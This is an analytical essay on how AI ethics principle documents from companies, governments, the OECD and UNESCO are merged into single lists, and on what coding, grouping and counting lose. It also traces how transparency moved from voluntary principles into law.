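# What gets lost when many AI ethics frameworks are merged into one

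## AI principle documents and what it means for them to agree

A principle document is a published statement of the values or rules that the development and use of artificial intelligence should respect. A typical one has a handful of headings, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, with a sentence or a paragraph under each. Most are what lawyers call soft law, meaning texts that can't be legally enforced but carry persuasive weight. Ienca and Vayena explained in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), a report for the Council of Europe, that such texts can influence decisions in practice much as binding regulations do.

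Companies, governments and other bodies have issued many AI principle documents since about 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Research institutions, intergovernmental organisations, non-profits and professional societies wrote most of the rest. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had one of its own. Twenty-four were written for the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 had no stated audience.

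A company may publish AI principles to set rules for its own staff, respond to a scandal, or have a say in lawmaking. Google, for example, tells policymakers that its principles can help guide policy. Governments often publish principles because they want the public to trust AI enough to use it. Jobin and colleagues report the suspicion that companies publish principles to avoid regulation, and Ienca and Vayena warn that conflicts of interest make company self-regulation especially likely to serve that purpose. These remarks don't prove anything about a particular company, but they are a reason not to assume that every signature reflects a considered moral view.

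A company can rewrite its AI principles without anyone else's consent, as Google has done. Google published its first principles in 2018, after employees objected to its part in a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets with AI. It promised not to build weapons designed to hurt people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it dropped both promises, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The current version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

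India's government has seven AI principles, which it calls sutras, after the Sanskrit word for a terse rule. A committee set up by the information technology ministry in July 2025 drafted them, and the ministry released them that November. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that the ministry's top official stressed that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation for now. One sutra is "Innovation over Restraint". The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the official explainer, says this means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before cautionary restraint.

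The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted five AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. By the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

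### Why people wanted one list

By 2019 people were complaining about the number of documents. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, called the problem "principle proliferation" and described it as a dilemma. If the documents are similar, most of them are redundant, but if they differ significantly, anyone trying to follow them will get confused. Either way, people who want to write laws or technical standards lose time working through the documents first.

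They think a "market for principles", in which organisations shop for the set they find most appealing, would be worse. A company whose product cannot explain its outputs could sign a list that is strong on safety and omits explanation, then truthfully report that it follows an ethical code. A single accepted list would prevent this only if its wording is definite, because an organisation might otherwise choose whichever reading of a vague word suits it.

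Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance in 2026 as increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding. Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups, argued the same year that shared frameworks provide a common language and help people coordinate, though it offered tools for mapping the existing instruments rather than a new master list. Governments have moved from voluntary guidelines to binding regulation at what *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) calls an unprecedented pace. This makes the older documents matter more, because a legislator who turns "transparency" into a legal duty has to decide what a firm must disclose and to whom.

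### Two ways of merging

Merging means producing one list or text from several principle documents. One way is for a reviewer to compare existing documents and draw up a list that covers them all. Floridi and Cowls did this with six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, and a report by a British House of Lords committee. They grouped all 47 principles from the six documents under five headings. A reviewer does not need the original issuers' consent to do this, and can be wrong about what their documents have in common.

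The other way is to negotiate. In May 2018 an OECD committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and elsewhere. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's output into a draft, approved it in March, and passed it to ministers, who adopted it in May.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, spent longer on its text. Its experts wrote a version, put it out for public consultation and revised it. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) then went to governments for written comments. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that when states met to discuss the text in June 2021, they stressed that it should complement existing instruments and not duplicate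 them. All 193 member states adopted the result that November, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.

The parties to a negotiated text did accept it, so their agreement cannot be refuted the way a reviewer's finding can, but how much they accepted is still an open question. A government that knows it will have to live with the text has a motive to press for general terms, loose enough to fit what it already does. A reviewer has no such motive but is also pushed towards general terms, because the headings must be broad enough to cover everything in the sample.

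The two methods also influence each other. Floridi chaired AI4People, a European forum that used the five-heading framework, and sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Floridi and Cowls say that this group largely adopted the framework in its 2019 guidelines, which in turn influenced the OECD. They then show that all five headings appear in the OECD's text. Some of that match is therefore inherited, and isn't evidence that the OECD arrived at the same values independently.

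### Agreement on words and agreement on requirements

Suppose two regulators both endorse "human oversight" of AI systems. The first means that a person must approve every decision before it takes effect, while the second means that a person must audit the decisions once a month. If a bank's system rejects a loan application and sends the refusal immediately, and an auditor reviews all the month's refusals at the end of the month, the bank has complied with the second regulator's rule but broken the first's.

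These regulators have reached verbal agreement, which means they accept the same words, whatever each takes them to require. Substantive agreement means accepting the same requirements, and we can test for it by checking whether the parties give the same verdicts on particular cases. The regulators disagree about the loan, but they would both find that a bank had failed if it ran its system for years without any human looking at it. Substantive agreement therefore comes in degrees, and it makes more sense to ask which cases a shared principle settles than whether the parties "really" agree. Parties can also agree substantively without using the same words. One body could write "intelligibility" and another "transparency", and both could demand the same explanation for the same rejected applicant.

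The actual documents are less definite than either invented regulator:

- The OECD asks for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner appropriate to the context. It also wants people to be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.
- Google commits itself to "appropriate human oversight" and does not define it. The earlier version of Google's *AI Principles* had "appropriate human direction and control", which sounds more demanding, although the same adjective was already there to soften it.
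- India's government wants humans to keep meaningful control "wherever possible", with effective oversight in support.
- UNESCO (2021) counts "inclusive public oversight" as part of human oversight, so an employee watching a screen may not be enough. It adds that, as a rule, nobody should cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

None of the four documents settles whether a person had to look at the bank's refusal before it went out. If a hospital let software decide on its own who gets the last intensive care bed, UNESCO's text would give a fairly clear answer, while the answer under the other three would depend much more on how someone interpreted "appropriate" or "possible".

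Vague wording is not evidence of disagreement, because two issuers who both write "appropriate" may have the same practice in mind or opposite ones. Finding out which requires specification, which means turning a general principle into a requirement definite enough for someone to meet or break.

Parties can also agree on a rule for different reasons. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers mostly present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while some want it for legal reasons or to build trust, and a few connect it with democracy. These differences don't matter as long as everyone asks for the same disclosure, but they can lead to disagreement about new cases. Someone who values disclosure because it builds trust may see little need for it in a system that users already trust, whereas someone who wants people to be able to contest decisions will still insist on it.

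The documents may also differ in how they rank their principles. India's government puts innovation ahead of restraint when other things are equal. The OECD calls its principles complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole. UNESCO acknowledges that its principles may conflict in practice and asks for a case-by-case assessment, guided by proportionality and human rights. Two governments with identical lists could still decide the same case differently if only one ranked its principles.

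Documents that agree on a rule may still differ on whom it binds. Jobin and colleagues found that some issuers named developers as responsible for what AI systems do, while others named designers, "institutions" or "industry". A software firm and a hospital may both endorse a rule on accountability, each assuming it applies to the other.

### Principlism

AI ethics borrowed the short list of broad principles from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out this approach to medical ethics, called principlism, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021), defenders of rival moral theories kept reaching stalemates over decisions, and Beauchamp and Childress wanted principles that most ethicists could accept whatever their theory. They chose four: respect for autonomy (people's right to make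 their own decisions), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice (treating people fairly, including in who gets what). *Principled effects*, a chapter on the book's influence, places these at a "mid-level", below grand theories such as utilitarianism but more general than the principles used in case-by-case ethics.

A doctor who accepts all four principles must still specify what each one requires in a particular case. The doctor must also balance them, deciding how much each weighs when they conflict, because a weightier principle can override any of them. *Medical ethics*, a BMJ article in favour of the approach, recommends the four as a common moral language but concedes that they "do not provide ordered rules". *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) goes further, arguing that both tasks depend on a theory of what is good for people and that principlism lacks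 one. If that is right, the disagreement that Beauchamp and Childress left out to get four acceptable principles comes back whenever somebody applies them.

Floridi and Cowls adopted the four principles and added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They called the overlap among their six documents "impressive and reassuring" but cautioned that similar terms often mean different things. Even for "do no harm", they could not tell from the documents whether the duty falls on the people who develop AI or on the technology, whereas in medicine it is clear who must avoid harming whom.

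### The legal record and three positions on AI

Law has a longer record of merging. American lawyers have condensed the decisions of many courts into restatements for about a century, and governments have negotiated common rules for international sales. Courts then had to use the merged wording to decide real disputes, and their rulings provide a way to check how much had been agreed.

There are three positions on the agreement among AI principle documents. The first is that the agreement is real, and that issuers in different countries and sectors keep listing the same few principles because they want much the same things. Sceptics hold that the shared words hide disagreement, which appears as soon as anyone has to say what fairness or oversight requires. Others grant that the wording is vague but defend it, arguing that people who differ over reasons and exact meanings still gain something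 by accepting common words.

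## How documents are merged and what each step removes

In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld felt that she was hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day. She told the Berkman Klein Center (2020), the Harvard research centre that published her work, that she recognised some of the vocabulary from one document to the next but could not tell how similar the documents were. To find out, she and her colleagues compared 36 of them side by side in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

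Reviewers who merge documents in this way mostly follow the same five steps:

1. Choose the documents.
2. Label passages by subject, which researchers call coding.
3. Put similar labels into groups.
4. Give each group a name.
5. Count the documents that have something in each group.

Every step leaves something out. Merging is meant to do this, because nobody can write a law from 84 separate documents, but readers of the final list usually can't see what was removed. The review by Jobin and colleagues is an exception. They published their search terms, their rules for including documents and a table of the labels under each heading, and in doing so disclosed most of the faults that anyone can find in their list.

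### Choosing the documents

Jobin and colleagues first found 27 usable documents through four web pages of links on AI ethics, then another 28 through Google searches for six English phrases. They found 17 more by following references and added 12 that turned up later, before they ended the search in April 2019. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, the languages they could read. This excluded documents that existed only in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, though one Japanese report qualified in an unofficial English translation.

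African and South American countries are missing from the sample, either because they had published few such documents by April 2019 or because the search missed them. The sample alone isn't enough to tell which. Central America and Central Asia also had very little presence. The team warned that their results may lean towards English, and that richer countries were shaping the debate at the risk of neglecting local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

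The gap has since narrowed, at least among governments. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found 95 national AI strategies published by the end of 2025, and a regional one from the African Union. A strategy covers more than principles, but nearly all of those they analysed include a commitment to ethical AI. Anyone who uses the 2019 counts to represent world opinion therefore leaves out most of what governments have written.

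The rules about which types of document to include also matter. Jobin and colleagues excluded legislation and official technical standards, which makes sense in a review of soft law. But one would expect laws and standards to contain the most definite requirements, so the sample leaned towards general wording even before the text was labelled. Other documents drop out for practical reasons. Palladino, in *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, built a sample partly from earlier reviews and had to omit entries whose links no longer worked.

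Floridi and Cowls were far more selective. They considered only recent documents about AI and society as a whole, from reputable organisations with at least national reach that brought together several kinds of participant. These criteria excluded any company's own principles, however influential the company. They chose six documents, all from global initiatives or western liberal democracies, and they acknowledge that the framework would benefit from other regions and cultures.

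They also dropped some principles before grouping the rest. They omitted the five on research from the Asilomar list of 23, and kept only three of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets. Without these omissions, their total would have been 57 instead of 47. They explain that the five research principles concern the practicalities of AI development in academia and industry, which is a fair reason to drop the one about research funding. But another of the five, "Race Avoidance", says that teams building AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. That seems to matter no less to society than the principles they kept.

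### Labelling the passages

One member of Jobin and colleagues' team read all the relevant text for the 84-document review and attached 3,457 labels to it. The team later found that 1,180 of these, about a third, concerned ethical principles. They sorted the rest into separate families covering technical matters, benefits and risks, the people involved, and means such as audits, taxes and education.

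A guideline might tell hospitals to hire outside auditors to check diagnostic software for bias. A coder could label the passage for bias, audits and hospitals, but the list of eleven principles uses only the bias label. Readers of the list learn that the guideline is about fairness, but not who has to do what. The team's article discusses audits and responsible parties at length, but most people see the list quoted without the article and so miss that information.

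A label also records what a passage is about, but not which position its author takes. The label "trust" covers passages in 28 of the 84 documents. Most of the passages that Jobin and colleagues describe call for trustworthy AI or for ways to build public trust, but one guideline warns against trusting AI too much. Some issuers think people must be able to understand AI in order to trust it, while another would rather make sure that AI meets public expectations, whether or not anyone understands it.

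Sources also split on responsibility. The software company Sage favours holding AI accountable in a similar way to people, whereas six other sources insist that only humans can be responsible for what a machine does. Both views are plainly about responsibility, so someone coding the documents can give them the same label without resolving a disagreement that a court would have to settle.

In many cases, merging cannot remove definitions because the original documents contain none. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers rarely define responsibility, often leave privacy undefined, and don't define dignity at all, beyond one remark that it belongs to humans and not to robots. Where an issuer was specific, however, labelling does remove detail. Among issuers that favour transparency, some want developers to disclose their source code, while others want them to disclose that they are using AI,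 how they use data, the evidence that the system works, its limitations, or how much money they have invested in it. A small firm could easily agree to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot but refuse to publish its code.

The passages also come from different kinds of organizations. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. A reader who knew this could ask whether companies prefer remedies that they control themselves, but the label "transparency" doesn't show who proposed each remedy.

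### Grouping the labels

Reviewers have good reason to group labels, because the documents use different words for the same idea and the same word for different ideas. A word count would miss some agreement and show agreement where there is none, which is why Palladino coded by hand. Someone has to decide to group "intelligibility" in one text with "understandable" in another, and such decisions are often right.

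In the study by Jobin and colleagues, two researchers grouped the labels into thirteen categories, then merged two of these into others that seemed close in meaning, which left eleven. The transparency category combined eight labels: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing. Some of these are properties of a system, and some are things a company does. Interpretability and disclosure, for example, are different enough that a bank can disclose everything it knows about a model that nobody can interpret.

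"Justice and fairness" took in sixteen labels, which fall roughly into five sets:

- justice, fairness, equality, equity and consistency
- bias and discrimination, or their absence
- inclusion, diversity and plurality
- accessibility, together with access and distribution
- reversibility, remedy, redress and challenge

A guideline that asked only for a right of appeal and another that asked only for more varied training data would each add one to the total for fairness, though a company could satisfy either while ignoring the other. The labels grouped under this heading can also conflict. A lender that applies one cut-off score to every applicant is being consistent, but someone who endorsed the same heading may criticise the resulting distribution of loans. Grouping the labels makes it possible to overlook the dispute about what fairness requires.

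The merged list also leaves out conflicts between its headings. Jobin and colleagues point out that some issuers want ever larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias, while others want people to have more control over their own data. The first aim belongs to fairness and the second to privacy. A developer can't fully satisfy both if they need medical records from an under-represented group whose members have declined to share them. The team found a similar conflict between avoiding harm regardless of the benefits and weighing harms against benefits.

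### Naming the groups

Jobin and colleagues drew on the ethics literature for their headings, and Floridi and Cowls compared their 47 principles with the four already used in medical ethics. Some of the similarity between AI ethics and medical ethics therefore comes from how reviewers sorted the principles.

Privacy is the clearest case. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same merger, reports that five of the six documents listed privacy as a principle and the sixth covered it under human rights. Only four explicitly included autonomy. Judged by frequency, privacy had the better claim to a heading. But medicine's list includes autonomy but not privacy, so autonomy became one of the five principles and privacy went under non-maleficence.

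The Asilomar principles warn about an arms race in AI weapons and about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that repeatedly improve their own abilities. Floridi and Cowls put both warnings under non-maleficence, along with privacy. The Asilomar principles also urge caution about assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Under this scheme, a clinic that encrypts its patient records and two governments that sign an arms control treaty are acting on the same principle. Perhaps they are at some level, but the people, the remedies and the stakes have almost nothing in common. Someone who sees only the five merged headings would not guess that any of the six source documents had mentioned an arms race.

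Accountability also changed category. The list of eleven places it under responsibility, along with liability and acting with integrity. Floridi and Cowls combined it with intelligibility to form explicability. Accountability and intelligibility are separable, since a manufacturer can accept full liability for a system that nobody can explain, or accept none for one it has explained in detail.

A document can get the same mark under the combined heading of explicability whether it asks for accountability or transparency. The two versions of the merger differ on which word one of the six documents used for this principle. That document came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Floridi and colleagues reported the word as "accountability" in 2018, and Floridi and Cowls reported it as "transparency" in 2019. The document gets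 the same mark in the table either way.

### Counting the documents

Jobin and colleagues found no principle that appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The team described these five, each present in more than half the documents, as an emerging convergence. Beneficence appeared in 41, just under half, followed by freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

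These counts treat a passing mention and a whole chapter alike. They also ignore ranking, so a government that puts safety above everything else adds one to the total for non-maleficence, just like a company that mentions safety last and briefly. Most issuers didn't rank their principles, so the counts can't recover an order of priority, but readers may mistake the counts for one. The totals of 73 for transparency and 13 for dignity show that more documents mention transparency, not that it matters more.

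The 84 documents are also not independent of one another. The sample includes three reports from the AI Now Institute, two texts each from Microsoft, IBM and Intel, and two versions of the same treatise from the engineers' association IEEE. It also includes all six documents that Floridi and Cowls merged, the action points from AI4People, and the European expert group's guidelines, which largely adopted the AI4People framework. Removing the repeats would probably leave transparency in first place, but it might change which principles appear in a majority of documents, since beneficence missed a majority by two.

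Rare principles are the most likely to be dropped at this stage. Fjeld and her colleagues reported that people often asked why sustainability did not feature more prominently in their results. They replied that they took AI's environmental impact seriously but had not found enough related material to make it a theme. That is a good answer as a description of 36 documents, but a count can't show why a principle is rare. Few people may care about it, the problem may be new, or the people who care about it may not have written any of the documents. Jobin and colleagues considered the neglect of sustainability a particular problem, given how much energy AI consumes.

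They were also careful about what their count established. They reported four kinds of substantive divergence among the documents:

- how issuers interpret the principles
- why they consider them important
- which issues, fields or people they apply them to
- how they think anyone should put them into practice

The team added that it was still unclear which principles should come first, how to resolve conflicts between them, and who should enforce them. They put the five principles and the four divergences in the same sentence of their summary, but later writers have mostly repeated only the principles.

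### Who is in the count

*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, looks for differences between types of author. It codes 40 English-language documents from 2016 to 2019, of which 14 came from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies.

Freedom appeared in ten of the public documents, nine of the expert documents and none of the company documents. That is 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, just short of a majority. Without the company documents, it would be 19 out of 28, or 68%, and a reviewer who used a majority as the test would have to call freedom a core principle. The result therefore depends on how many company documents the reviewer includes.

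Dignity was missing from all 12 company documents but appeared in half of the 14 expert documents and six of the 14 public ones. Ten public documents mentioned democracy and the rule of law, as did six expert documents and one company document, from the games software firm Unity Technologies. The groups differed even on explainability, which most reviews treat as common ground. It appeared in 13 public documents and 12 expert ones, but only six company ones.

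Rudschies and colleagues suspect that self-interest explains part of this. Companies tended to choose principles that the law already required or that engineers could address with a technical fix, and they may be reluctant to volunteer for further restraints. That is plausible, but the companies' documents also contained considerably fewer principles overall, and a short list omits more whatever its author's motives. Five of the 12 also endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom and dignity, so the zeros partly reflect a choice not to name those rights separately. Yet even with shorter lists, companies named transparency and privacy about as often as everyone else. With only 12 company documents, each one moves a percentage by more than eight points, so the pattern is suggestive but the exact figures are unreliable.

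Their larger objection is to choosing principles by frequency at all. A list of the most common principles will reflect whoever publishes the most documents, and a principle can drop out because one group doesn't mention it, however strongly the others feel about it. They want reviewers to study where the documents differ as well as where they agree. That seems right, but it doesn't give a short list to a legislator who wants one.

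### Separating values, principles and requirements

Most reviews list human well-being, transparency and the right to opt out together, though these are different kinds of things. Palladino separates them into values, principles and requirements. Values are goals for society, such as sustainability. Principles are rules for how AI systems should function, such as transparency. Requirements are the conditions for fulfilling a principle, such as giving people access to data and code. The scheme has nine values, six principles and 30 requirements, drawn from 61 documents.

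Fewer documents include specific requirements than the broad principles behind them. Transparency was in 54 of the 61 documents and explainability in 50, but documentation was in only 35, traceability in 20, and access to data and code in eight. Human control was in 30, but human review of automated decisions was in only 15, and the ability to opt out in seven. A bank that wants to know whether software may refuse a loan by itself would learn more from the 15 documents that call for human review than from the fact that about half of all the documents favour human control.

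More specific demands do not always appear in fewer documents. More documents called for the prevention of bias (48) than for the broader goal of fairness (39), which suggests that issuers can agree on more than generalities. But preventing bias is still a fairly loose requirement, because a developer has to decide which differences between groups count as bias.

Palladino concludes that the issuers share a vocabulary and some general principles, but hardly share a normative framework. The meaning of a principle depends on the combination of requirements under it, and that combination can vary between issuers.

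Even this scheme loses a good deal. The coding began with more than 80 elements. Removing overlapping and infrequent ones reduced the list to 49, and it was then cut to 45. The final scheme omits the involvement of many kinds of stakeholder, which appeared in 19 documents, but includes data minimisation (collecting no more data than one needs), which appeared in three. It also omits a ban on surveillance, which appeared in four. Palladino had outside experts check samples of the coding, but concedes that some arbitrariness in matching labels to concepts was unavoidable.

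### Why reviewers get different results

Comparing where each review puts the same item makes the arbitrariness easier to see:

| Item | Jobin and colleagues | Floridi and Cowls | Palladino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Principle | Part of non-maleficence | Principle |
| Accountability | Part of responsibility | Part of explicability | Principle |
| Security | Part of non-maleficence | Part of non-maleficence | Requirement under reliability |
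| Dignity | Principle | Part of beneficence | Value |
| Sustainability | Principle | Part of beneficence | Value |
| Solidarity | Principle | Part of justice | No entry |
| AI arms race | A risk, outside the principles | Part of non-maleficence | No entry |

Placing one principle under another's heading can be reasonable, but it can mislead even careful readers. Rudschies and colleagues compared the core principles in four earlier reviews: AI4People, the 84-document review, Fjeld's, and the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's review of 22 guidelines. They concluded that justice and fairness was the only principle that all four treated as core. Their table leaves privacy blank for AI4People, although AI4People found privacy in the documents and put it under non-maleficence. Privacy and accountability both appear under some heading in all four reviews, so some of the disagreement between reviewers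 is only a difference in how they grouped the principles.

The percentages vary too. Fjeld and her colleagues found privacy in 97% of their 36 documents, while Jobin and colleagues found it in 56% of their 84. Both counts may be correct, but a reader who saw only one would think support for privacy was either nearly universal or barely a majority.

Reviews that merge AI ethics documents use headings that cover different things. Fjeld's team counted consent and people's control over their data as parts of privacy, as did Palladino, whose scheme started largely from theirs. Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy, together with the right to decide what happens to information about oneself. A document that demanded consent for the use of personal data, but never used the word "privacy", could therefore count towards privacy in Fjeld's review and autonomy in Jobin's. Readers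 can't tell from the published totals how many documents fit that description.

The samples probably matter more. Fjeld's team picked prominent documents, most of which try to cover the whole field. Jobin and colleagues took everything eligible that they could find, including texts on gender inclusion, self-driving cars and the future of work, whose authors had less reason to discuss privacy. They also read only the relevant part of some longer reports. The other two reviews fall in between. Rudschies and colleagues found privacy in 87.5% of 40 documents, and Palladino, who excluded single-issue texts, found it in 75% of 61. Across the four reviews, the share falls as the sample grows. Four reviews are too few to prove anything, but this is what one would expect if the best-known documents are the most comprehensive and larger samples include more narrow ones.

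A count can depend on small decisions, even within one review. In one table, Rudschies and colleagues report that 97.5% of documents mention transparency, and in another they report 95%, a difference of one document.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Older reviews describe these losses openly, so newer ones could have avoided some of them. Some newer reviews do better, but others add another round of merging.

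*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) merged ten earlier reviews. The reviews sampled between six and 200 texts each and arrived at between three and ten core principles. Since these reviews were already merged lists, anything removed in making them was missing from the start. The paper also mentions the five converging principles of the 84-document review but omits its four divergences.

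The ten lists used different headings, so Papademas and colleagues merged them further, into headings such as "Safety/Security/Non-Maleficence" and "Humanity/Beneficence/Sustainability". Sustainability, which was in only 14 of the 84 documents, now shares a heading with two much more common ideas, and a reader can no longer tell that it was rare. They also combined explicability with accountability, although half of explicability was intelligibility, which fits their separate heading for transparency and explainability. None of the combined headings covers artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people in all areas), which a 2018 review by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu had listed among its ten core terms.

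Papademas and colleagues then compared their results with the seven requirements of the European expert group and found a close match. They adopted the European list for the rest of their work, although it lacks responsibility, one of their own highest-scoring principles. The European group had drawn on the AI4People framework, which was also one of the ten reviews, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Papademas and colleagues wanted to score the trustworthiness of AI systems with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The calculation may be sound, but it depends on the list of requirements and can't correct for anything lost when people compiled that list.

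*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral dissertation (Du, 2025), keeps the issuers separate for longer. It covers texts from the European Union, the United States, China and the IEEE between 2017 and 2024, and codes regulatory approaches, institutions and risk management as well as ethical principles. This preserves differences that a list of principles would hide. For example, binding legislation accounts for 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese material, while the American approach relies more on voluntary frameworks. But the method still counts mentions, and a topic can come up often because it is important or controversial, or because the drafters repeated themselves.

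Du ends by proposing a hybrid of European protection of rights, American support for innovation, Chinese strategic planning and the IEEE's technical guidance. Each system achieved its strengths partly by giving up some of the others. Listing both rights and innovation as strengths doesn't settle which should give way when a right blocks a product that an American regulator would have allowed, so somebody still has to decide.

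The comparison of national strategies is the most careful of the three. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones, recorded goals, approaches and principles separately at both a broad and a specific level, and tracked changes over time. Their sample is much less western than the older ones. Of the three regional strategies, the African Union's aligned most closely with its members' own strategies.

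Keeping the levels separate revealed differences that a reviewer coding only the broad level would have missed. Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national AI research and 68 include ethical AI use, but Faveri and Bhasin found persistent divergence over human rights goals, public participation in governance, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. They use the term "divergence within convergence" for this kind of pattern, in which governments adopt similar high-level language but differ over how to carry it out.

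The method still records whether a strategy contains an element, and counting those records doesn't show what a government meant by it. "Ethical AI use" is vaguer than any of the eleven headings from 2019. A government can be counted among the 68 without committing itself to human rights, public participation or inclusion.

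## The case that the agreement is real

Fjeld and her colleagues found eight themes in their 36 documents, including privacy, transparency, fairness and human control of technology. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight, which the team took as a sign that the discussion was converging. They suggested the themes might be the "normative core" of a principle-based approach to AI, at least among the communities that wrote the documents.

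People who think the agreement is real point to how varied the groups that wrote the frameworks were. An engineers' association, a committee of the House of Lords and a partnership that includes technology companies have different interests, and nobody told them what to put in their lists, yet their lists still overlap. Governments with very different politics have since adopted common texts, and legislators have turned some of the principles into legal duties. All this would be odd if the words had no definite meaning.

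People who think the agreement is real can accept that merging removes a lot of detail. Countries define murder differently and disagree about self-defence, but they all agree that murder is wrong, which is enough to settle most killings. Similarly, two organisations may disagree about what a bank must tell a rejected applicant, but both would condemn a bank that lied about using software to reject applicants. On this view, critics focus on hard cases because the easy ones are already settled.

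### Governments that adopted the same text

In June 2019, a month after the OECD's members adopted their AI principles, the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set drawn from them. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so this is more surprising than agreement among the OECD's members, which are mostly wealthy democracies.

UNESCO's text has wider support. China and the United Kingdom were among the 193 member states that adopted it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States, where many leading AI companies are based, was not a member of UNESCO at the time, though it had endorsed the OECD's principles.

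The long drafting process gave governments and the public many chances to object, and UNESCO received more than 50,000 comments on its experts' first version alone. The text became stricter in some places. The adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a ban on social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result) that was not in the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020).

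In other places the text became looser. The experts' September 2020 draft recommended that states apply its provisions. By the following June, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommended that they do so "on a voluntary basis". The experts had hoped common standards would help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms", but the later text refers only to "developing" norms. The experts had also said they were addressing features of AI "on which there is large international consensus", a phrase the later text dropped.

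A UNESCO recommendation is not binding, so the word "voluntary" changed little in law, and the drafters may have had another reason to drop the remark about consensus. Still, one would expect these edits from governments that accepted the principles more readily than any obligation to act on them.

### How transparency became a legal duty

Transparency is a good principle to test because it appears in more documents than any other and anyone can follow its wording from the early lists into law.

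The early wording was short. One of the Asilomar principles of 2017 reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It doesn't specify who is entitled to the answer. Floridi and Cowls record that the House of Lords committee used "intelligibility", while the Partnership on AI wanted systems to be "understandable and interpretable". A company could not have told from any of these what it had to disclose.

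European law was already more definite. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Some of the law on transparency therefore came before the ethical principles, and the people who wrote the principles could draw on it.

In 2019 the OECD also asked for "meaningful information", so that people would have a general understanding of AI systems, know when they were dealing with one, and understand its outcome. Anyone adversely affected should be able to challenge the outcome, using "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. This added a good deal to the early documents by specifying who should receive information and what it should cover. But companies only had to provide information that was "appropriate to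 the context".

UNESCO's experts started from a weaker position on sharing code. In May 2020 they wrote that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets". In the text it adopted the following year, UNESCO stated that transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets" where there is a serious threat to human rights. This nearly reverses the earlier position, although "may" leaves open when sharing is required.

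The adopted text also gives people more help in contesting a decision that affects their rights. They should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who is "able to review and correct the decision". The OECD's version allowed people to challenge a decision but didn't provide for a person with the power to change it.

The OECD's 2024 revision, which the OECD describes as clarifying what information to provide, added some requirements and loosened others. The OECD now wants people to learn about the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems. It also extended the plain explanation to everyone affected, not only those who challenge an outcome, and added data sources to what the explanation should cover. But companies need to give this explanation only "where feasible and useful", a condition that was not in the 2019 text. People who want to challenge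 a result should still receive information that lets them do so, but the clause on challenges no longer requires that information to be plain or to cover the factors and logic behind the result.

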